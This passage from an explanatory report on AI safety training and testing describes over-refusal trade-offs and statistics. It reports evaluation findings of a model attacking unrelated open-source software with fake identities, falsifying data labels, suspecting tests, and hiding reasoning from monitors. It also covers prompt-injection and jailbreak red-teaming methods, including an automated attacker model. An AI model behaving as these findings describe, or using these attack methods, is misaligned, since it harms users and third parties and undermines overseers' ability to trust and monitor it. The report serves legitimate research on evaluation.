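| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
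| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The best answer here is safe and somewhat useful. But the answer with a minor violation scores higher than a flat refusal, so this approach works only if truly dangerous answers get a safety score close to zero.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not specific help that would make a theft easier. If a user says they intend to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

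To test the change, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training. It used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly less serious.

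Its answers to malicious requests were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because OpenAI's scale gave a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition.

Human reviewers provide better evidence because OpenAI did not show them its policy. They compared the two versions on 2,000 requests and rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and the old one more helpful in 30%.

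GPT-5 improved on o3 by a larger margin, with a safety score 9 percentage points higher on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. OpenAI rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, GPT-5 was also newer and more capable in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new training.

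Other researchers have since worked on improving the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that makes refusals more constructive by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes, without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How much human feedback leading models still use

Leading companies still use human ratings, but they don't publish enough to show how much of the training depends on them.

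Anthropic wrote in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it trains its models towards the values in a written constitution. It also hires crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". So people were still comparing answers more than three years after Constitutional AI, but Anthropic did not describe their contribution in more detail. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, listed the training data and methods as undisclosed.

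Google described its methods more fully in 2025, when it answered a survey by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company used human preference data and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Google finds a fault in a model's behaviour, it has people and automated methods revise the answers, and it describes the automated methods as loosely inspired by Constitutional AI. Google declined to say where its new human data came from, citing safety and security, and CRFM gave it zero out of one on that question.

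OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-6 Astra to reason and to follow the company's policies. It gives no figure for human ratings there either.

The people involved seem to have moved towards writing principles, attacking models and checking the automated graders. Developers haven't published a figure for these models comparable to InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked requests, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the feedback is human. That share matters when judging a safety claim, because if one model writes the training answers, another scores them and a third grades the final test, all three may miss the same problem, one that a human reviewer would notice.

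### The trade-off with over-refusal

Any training that rewards refusals will also produce some unnecessary ones. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in almost the same words, and a model that has learned to refuse one will tend to refuse the other. A developer can make the model more or less strict, but with a given model and training method, reducing unnecessary refusals usually leads to more harmful answers, and vice versa.

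*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests. It refused 0.23% of benign ones, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The commentary describes this refusal rate as significantly worse but still acceptable, because the tests covered sensitive subjects and users can often get an answer by explaining themselves.

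Even these small percentages can produce many unnecessary refusals, because legitimate requests are far more common than harmful ones. If a model received a million requests on sensitive subjects and 1% were harmful, at Opus 4.5's rates it would answer 22 harmful requests and refuse nearly 2,300 legitimate ones. At Sonnet 4.5's rate it would refuse about 500. Real requests differ from test questions, so the actual numbers could be very different, but unnecessary refusals would probably still be much more common than harmful answers. Whether they are justified depends on the subject. Refusing a few thousand legitimate requests is reasonable if it stops one attempt at a pandemic, but not if it stops one rude joke.

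Better training can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones overall. The trade-off can still worsen in one subject while overall results improve, so developers should report both error rates for each subject. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of safety testing, also recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, and cautions against assuming that improving one must always reduce the other.

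A developer can also set different limits for different users, as OpenAI does with Astra for teenagers and risky accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained the stricter limits for risky accounts into the model. Most adults then face fewer refusals, but how well this works depends on how accurately the system identifies teenagers and risky accounts.

Some over-refusal comes from outside the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguard classifiers, separate systems that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In its apps, a blocked request goes to an older, less capable Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put broad coverage first to release Fable 5 sooner, and said it would make the classifiers more precise later. This over-refusal is easier to fix after release because the company can adjust a classifier without retraining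 the model.

### How trained refusals fail

A model can refuse every harmful request in a test and still be easy to jailbreak. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found one reason by comparing two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their versions from before safety training. The training had mostly changed the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer.

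The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and much of its safety came from these openings. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the test requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even a model without safety training will usually continue a refusal that has already begun.

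If an attack gets a model past its usual opening, the rest of the answer may be almost as harmful as it would have been without safety training. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Training can therefore make a complete harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its opening.

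RLHF encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, which makes it hard for them to turn back after a harmful opening.

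#### Making refusals deeper

To counter attacks that depend on an answer starting harmfully, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary requests and 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The success rate of these attacks fell from between 42% and 57% to less than 5%. Another type of attack still worked 18% of the time, down from 37%. The model became only slightly less useful.

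The order of training may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged method with standard DPO on three models. It measured how much each method reduced the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. The staged method's total reduction was about three times as large as DPO's, and it was still much larger between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

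*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead makes use of the shallowness. It trains a model to write down an explicit decision before replying, and experiments on 104 harmful requests indicated that this decision controls the reply. This gives developers one place to check and strengthen, but also makes that place very important to protect.

#### Whether safety is only a thin layer

Several studies have traced refusals to small parts of a model's network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work in which about 5% of the neurons, the network's basic units, accounted for over 90% of the effect of safety training. The paper investigates whether different training methods would spread the behaviour across more of the network.

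*EvalSafetyGap* argues that the studies don't show that safety training just adds a removable filter to a dangerous model, because they cover only certain models and attacks, and finding where one kind of refusal happens doesn't show that all safe behaviour happens there.

There is also evidence that models contain more information about harm than their behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity after inserting, partway through an answer, the markers that normally begin an assistant's reply. The activity at those markers clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction grew stronger as the answer went on. The models had the information they needed to stop, but their training had not reliably connected it to stopping. This is encouraging because connecting existing information to a refusal is probably easier than teaching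 a model what harm is.

#### Later fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and this can undo refusals even when the customer means no harm. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an ordinary set of conversation summaries, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23%. Gemma's rate barely changed after the same training, so the size of the effect depends on the model. Training on deliberately harmful examples raised the rate far more in both models.

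The researchers then changed the fine-tuning method to penalise large changes to the first five tokens of an answer. With this change, Llama 2's rate after the summary training was only 3%, and the model learned the task almost as well. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers could use this protection, but it can't force people who download a model to use it.

Retraining by the developer carries a similar risk. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites findings that further post-training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can weaken safety. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pre-trained behaviour. It proposes starting safety training during pre-training, so that models have less unsafe behaviour to drift back to.

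Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because these experiments require access to a model's weights. Astra may be much less fragile. OpenAI says new training made it significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including by an automated attacker that the company had kept out of training. But these tests measure how often a model resists particular attacks, not how deep its refusals go or how well they would survive further fine-tuning.

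## Attacking the model: red-teaming by people and by other models

After training the limits into a model, the developer has people and other AI models attack it to find failures that the fixed tests were not designed to catch.

### Running an exercise

The team first chooses which harms to look for and writes a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can control. For example, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in late 2025 on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

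*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios. Each specified an ordinary task for the model, the one place where the attacker could insert text, the harmful action the attacker had to cause, and what counted as success. In one, the attacker had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read without the user noticing.

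Next, the team recruits attackers with the right skills for the harm being tested. Gray Swan attracted 464 participants by offering $40,000 in prizes, but tests about biological weapons need specialists who can tell whether an answer would work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) also treats how much access attackers get and what guidance they receive as design decisions.

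The team then decides exactly which version of the model to test, and with which settings and safeguards. Gray Swan hid the names of the 13 models it tested so that participants couldn't target a favourite. It also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of them to make the comparison with models that lack it fairer, so the results may not hold for customers who leave reasoning on.

The attackers also need a set allowance of attempts, hours or computing power. Gray Swan set no limit on attempts while the competition was open, and participants made about 272,000.

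A program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, another model also judged whether the final message concealed what had happened. By these standards, 8,648 attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

Finally, the team ranks its findings by severity, which depends on how bad the harm is, how reliably the attack works, and how much skill it takes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, so a single success is a poor basis for a ranking. But one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and a fault like that should rank near the top. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording such a family as one class of vulnerability, with each specific attack listed under it.

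### Open-ended attacks by people

Anthropic ran one of the first large exercises of this kind. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The instructions were very open-ended, and participants chose a topic and tried, over about four turns of conversation, to make the assistant say something offensive or harmful.

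At each turn, participants saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. This doubled their chances of catching a fault and gave Anthropic comparisons for training a reward model. At the end, they rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

The best-known finding is that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, while plain models did not. But this result is based on the reward model's scores, which Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on. The participants' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

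People were good at finding subtle failures. Attempts to get help with lying or cheating, for example, succeeded relatively often compared with attempts to get hate speech. But the gaps in the data were large:

- Nobody tried to get malicious code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code.
- Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data.
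- Some participants asked for bomb-making instructions, and the researchers doubted that they could judge whether the answers were correct.
- Most were paid per set of conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template.

About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on what they thought to try. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, they often disagreed with the attackers and with each other. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

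### Attacks by another model

Earlier in 2022, researchers at DeepMind had tried using a model as the attacker. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to find offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for provoking offensive replies. Its success rate rose tenfold, to more than 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the same word. It was repeating one pattern that worked, so the rise did not mean it had found ten times as many faults.

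Automated testing found failures that few people would think to look for. For example, the chatbot gave out real phone numbers, including hospitals' numbers, as its own contact details. Many failures also followed innocent questions. Only 2.3% of the first set of automated questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of a set written by paid human attackers. However, the method can find only failures that its classifier detects, and Perez and colleagues recommended using it alongside manual testing.

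OpenAI later worked on the repetition problem by rewarding attackers for variety as well as success. In July 2026 it described a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, which it had built from GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, a round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal such as stealing private data.
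2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft.
3. It submits a final version. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender encounters the attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
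5. The program updates both models.

With a single defender, the attacker again settled on a narrow set of attacks. Using several defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to probe each one. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) compares its attacking model with human attackers in a replica of the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and people in 13%. It also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

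Some of this advantage comes from practice against the target. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had no practice attempts, and much better when it did. GPT-Red's special training seems to matter most on hard problems. In a set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks.

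The 84% figure also leaves out the important work people had already done in designing the scenarios, choosing the goals and deciding where the attacker could insert text. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. A company that replaced its human testers with GPT-Red would probably find far more attacks of the kinds it already knew about, but fewer unexpected ones.

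OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks and with automated attackers that read each answer and changed their approach over several turns. The fixed set is useful for checking whether an old fault has come back. OpenAI scored the model on its worst result, so with ten attempts allowed, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

### Counting the attempts

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. In the 2025 competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model. But over a few weeks, participants made about 12,000 attempts on it and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

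Researchers often mistakenly compare success rates from a single attempt at each request with success rates from many attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method, with 392 attempts at each request, and 31% for an older method, with one attempt. They also repeated a set of undisguised requests 50 times each, with the model set to give highly varied answers, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Some jailbreaks may owe much of their reputation to the number of attempts made.

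If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

This helps in reading Astra's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, selected from competitions held in early 2026. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Solving for p gives:

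- Astra: 1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − (1 − 0.270)^(1/15) ≈ 2.1%

These are the lowest single-attempt averages consistent with the results under independent attempts, because real scenarios are not equally difficult. Once an attacker has succeeded in a weak scenario, further successes there do not raise the 15-attempt rate. If the weakness is concentrated in a few scenarios, the average attempt must therefore succeed more often to produce the same 8.5%. Three made-up cases show how much this matters:

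| Where the model is weak | Success per attempt there | Average over all scenarios | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally in every scenario | 0.6% | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| Only in a tenth of scenarios | 11.9% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Only in 8.5% of scenarios, where every attack works | 100% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Real attack results are clearly uneven across scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If all scenarios were equally hard, a 4.7% chance per attempt would produce 99% success within 100 attempts. Estimating the single-attempt rate from the 63% figure would give about 1%, roughly a fifth of the measured rate.

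Consistent results can also look contradictory when they are counted differently. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 in their replica of the competition, while Gray Swan's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 27.0%. A model that fails on 2% to 4% of attempts could easily produce both figures.

Attack success rates are comparable only when models face the same attacks, even if the number of attempts is the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Opus 5's rate is lower than Astra's 8.5%, but the two models may have faced different attacks because Gray Swan keeps collecting new ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition by August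 2026.

An attack's chance of working on another model also depends on which model it first beat. In the 2025 data, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks taken from one of the weakest models never worked on Opus 4.5. The 1,810 attacks are stronger than average because organisers chose them from attacks that had succeeded. But people wrote them months before Astra's release, and someone who could study Astra itself might write more effective ones.

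The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. A company can ban an account after a few suspicious requests, so 15 attempts may be realistic for some jailbreaks. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page gets a new attempt every time an AI agent reads it.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

All these figures also depend on the grader. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers, only five of which developed their own definition of harm. Most used one built into an existing dataset, classifier or set of instructions for a grading model.

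The researchers then gave eight automated graders the same answers from two small open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For one type of attack, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader put it at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another put it at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. A single human reader found little difference between the two models.

Some graders made mistakes, including one that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others measured different things, either whether the model had complied or whether its answer could do any harm. A model that responds to a request for fake news with an absurd joke has complied in a sense, but nobody is likely to believe the joke.

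Grading errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader catches 90% of those but wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. As models become more robust, developers need better graders to see whether the models are still improving, and people should check a sample of the grader's decisions for each model separately.

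### Testing the bare model and the full product

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in use, but it reported Gray Swan benchmark results with safeguards enabled. Developers need both kinds of test to learn how well a model resists attacks by itself and with its safeguards.

If a company tested only the full product, a good classifier could hide weaknesses in the model itself. Those weaknesses would appear when an attacker got past the classifier, or when the company used the model without it. Similarly, Anthropic found some child-safety weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5 and largely dealt with them by changing the standing instructions in its own app. Other businesses' apps built on the same model would not automatically get those instructions, and Anthropic said it was working to fix the weaknesses in training.

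Testing a model only without its safeguards can overstate the danger to users, and it does not show how much each safeguard contributes. VentureBeat reported results with and without safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, from tests in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Safeguards lowered attackers' success rate by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still better than even odds. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a result from one setting is a poor guide to another.

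A complete product also has faults that no test of the model alone would find. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part involves AI, and that components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

### Criticism, and replies from security practice

Red-teaming is an old practice in computer security, and people from that field have criticised the AI version as loosely defined. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming lacks formal procedures, realistic imitation of attackers and responsible ways to disclose its findings. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which described planning before the exercise or a systematic analysis of vulnerabilities. The review also covered 69 papers on conventional red-teaming, and none of those involved attacking an AI component.

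They propose borrowing from security practice. Written rules of engagement set out what the attackers may do, threat models tie the exercise to realistic opponents, and coordinated disclosure gives those responsible for a system time to respond before a flaw becomes public. Others argue that AI is different enough to need its own institutions, and that imposing the wrong structure could hold back a fast-changing field.

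The security approach fits prompt injection very well, which involves an intruder, a target and something to steal. It fits less well when a chatbot gradually encourages a vulnerable user to harm themselves, because there may be no attacker and a psychologist is more likely than a hacker to notice the problem. Recording the model version, safeguards, budget and grading rules would improve both kinds of exercise without stopping testers from exploring freely.

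A more basic criticism is that red-teaming can reveal faults but cannot prove a model safe, because an attack that fails once may work on another attempt or for another attacker. Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5 recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for the rare cases that work rather than choosing at random.

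Security specialists have long accepted this limitation. They also work around flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. They block the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add layers of protection so that a single failure does not let an attacker succeed. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, and advise against designs that depend on the model being perfectly secure.

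A company can add such layers later only if it keeps the model on its own computers. People who download a model can remove the surrounding safeguards and attack it as often as they like.

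## Giving outside testers access before release

Developers also bring in outsiders to test a model before its release. Some have rare expertise, such as experience growing viruses in a laboratory. Outsiders may also notice problems the developer's staff missed. And the public has more reason to believe a safety claim if someone with no stake in the launch has checked it.

OpenAI gives several examples of outside testing in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Scientists tested how well its o1 models could plan biology experiments, since judging such plans takes laboratory experience. Other testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Others got past the block on sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened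 the block before release.

### How OpenAI organises outside testing

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results and have some idea what the model will be good at. Testers can then add areas or narrow the existing ones. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading images and bias, so it needed different testers. Testers may be individuals, academic groups, specialist companies or entrants in a public competition.

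OpenAI then decides which version the outside testers will test. Findings from an early version may be obsolete after further training. Only the released product includes all the safeguards, such as account bans, but by then the public is already using it.

How testers reach the model affects what they can test. Through an API, they can send thousands of requests automatically. In the ordinary chat window, they see what users will experience, and a feedback tool can display several answers side by side. Testers also get written instructions that describe the model, its safeguards and the areas to test. OpenAI often leaves these instructions open-ended when it is looking for unexpected risks.

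Testers record each request and answer, the type of harm, how serious they think it is, and why. OpenAI's staff then check whether the answer breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one.

Developers turn some of the testers' findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like those the testers had found, then used another GPT-4 program to check whether the system refused them or reworded them safely.

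Google paid the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and OpenAI had earlier paid its GPT-4 testers. OpenAI recommends fair pay, informed consent and mental health support, because testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material.

Developers can require testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and follow written rules for the test. Secrecy serves safety because a tester who published a working jailbreak would help attackers. OpenAI also points out that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. A tester who values that advantage has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

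### Model access, information and time

A good tester can still learn very little without enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They divide model access into three depths:

- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. They may also get a helpful-only version, or be able to turn off the safeguard classifiers.
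- With grey-box access, they also get a limited view of what happens inside. For example, they may see how likely the model was to choose each possible next token, or how a classifier responded. They may also be able to fine-tune the model on their own data.
- With white-box access, they can examine and change all of the model's internal activity. They can also see its gradients, which show how small changes to the inputs or weights would change the output.

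Deeper access makes rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose a model should answer a question with "no" but answers "yes" once in every 600 tries. A black-box tester would have to ask about 1,800 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a "yes". A grey-box tester could read the probability of "yes" after asking once. Seeing probabilities helps much less with long tasks, because a model can go wrong in so many ways.

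White-box methods have found harmful behaviour in open models that black-box tests missed. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried full white-box access on a closed model. Developers worry that a tester could use this access to work out the model's design, or even recover some of its weights.

Information about a model helps testers interpret its behaviour. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or its standing instructions may forbid an answer. Testers who can read those instructions can often tell which. Testers who can see the developer's own results can also check theirs against them. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such a statement is useful, but much less so than seeing the results.

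The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, testers can run existing tests and try known attacks, but they usually can't design new tests for the model or repeat those that went wrong. If testers have longer, though, the developer may keep changing the model while they test an old version.

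Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, written reasoning and the option to turn off classifiers | Standing instructions, broad description of training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier responses | Also detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
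| 3 | Also full internal activity, gradients and direct access to classifiers | Also full internal reports, transcripts and safety training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 access for minor updates, level 2 for large jumps in capability, and level 3 when the release decision depends on the outside testers' results. They think companies could already provide level 2. The Code requires only "appropriate" access, which they interpret as at least level 1.

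### Whether access had improved by 2026

Google's outside testers had several weeks with a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had black-box access and could turn the safety filters down or off. They designed their own tests, and some worked full-time while others spent one to three days a week. They checked in regularly with Google's staff, who gave them feedback on what to test next.

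By September 2026, some testers had deeper access but others had very little time. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies catastrophic biological risks, a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra. Four private red-teaming companies had grey-box access and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. But Apollo Research had only three days, less than a sixth of the time the Code considers appropriate. It could read the model's reasoning while testing at scale on only two of those days.

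UK AISI also reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It couldn't complete its tests of whether Astra could escape monitoring while working as an agent. Those tests matter because an agent has many more opportunities to do harm than a model that only answers questions.

### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

#### Biology

SecureBio tested what Astra knew, what it could do, and how well its safeguards worked. On a virology test, Astra correctly answered 57.8% of the questions it did not refuse, the highest score SecureBio had seen. This supports OpenAI's own result on 322 virology questions from SecureBio, which is about 60% when calculated the same way. On two other tests of biological knowledge, Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

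The helpful-only version showed a clearer improvement on practical tasks. In a test of rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for Sol.

Another test measured how well a model could evade screening for dangerous biological material. The helpful-only versions of Astra and Sol had almost identical average scores, 0.728 and 0.726. These averages did not show that Astra had given the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks for both its strategy and its success at evasion. SecureBio's experts found possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability, so it might not work in practice.

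Astra's safeguards did worse in SecureBio's tests than in OpenAI's. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and gave substantive answers to the rest. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's safety score was nearly perfect on severe biology requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones. The two organisations used different requests and scoring, and SecureBio has noted that the answers a model gives vary in how risky they are. But the gap is large enough that someone relying only on OpenAI's figures could get too favourable an impression of the safeguards.

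#### Cybersecurity

Irregular, a security laboratory, tested Astra in isolated environments without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system.

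Astra also solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol. Astra's average success rate was 59%. It was weakest at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time, compared with 100% in tests of finding flaws and simulating attacks on networks. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges in the main set.

Irregular estimated that, at the same price per token, each successful attack cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. A lower cost lets an attacker make more attempts.

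#### Behaviour and monitoring

UK AISI found a problem that OpenAI's test with a planted target had not shown. UK AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises, but made it look as though someone had accidentally left the internet connected. The whole environment was simulated, so Astra could not harm anyone.

In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked open-source software that had nothing to do with its task. For example, it tried to slip malicious code into other people's projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. This happened in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, but real users will not always think to give such clear instructions.

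Astra often suspected that the environment was fake. If it attacks only when this suspicion is correct, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But UK AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulations before attacking them.

UK AISI found no sign that Astra sabotaged AI safety research when it had the chance. Apollo Research studied a related problem by giving Astra data to label in a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing Astra do this at least once, so it needed to be able to run the model many times.

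In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo said that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Monitors rely on a model's written reasoning to detect bad intentions, so UK AISI also measured how much Astra could do without writing its reasoning down. Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. It also followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48%. These abilities could help it hide a harmful plan, although UK AISI did not test whether it could get past a monitor.

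The four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI had access to Astra's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, and its own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with cyberattacks. This deeper access may partly explain the difference, though the two efforts are not directly comparable.

### Longer work with government institutes

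In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found. Combined with other weaknesses, these flaws could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

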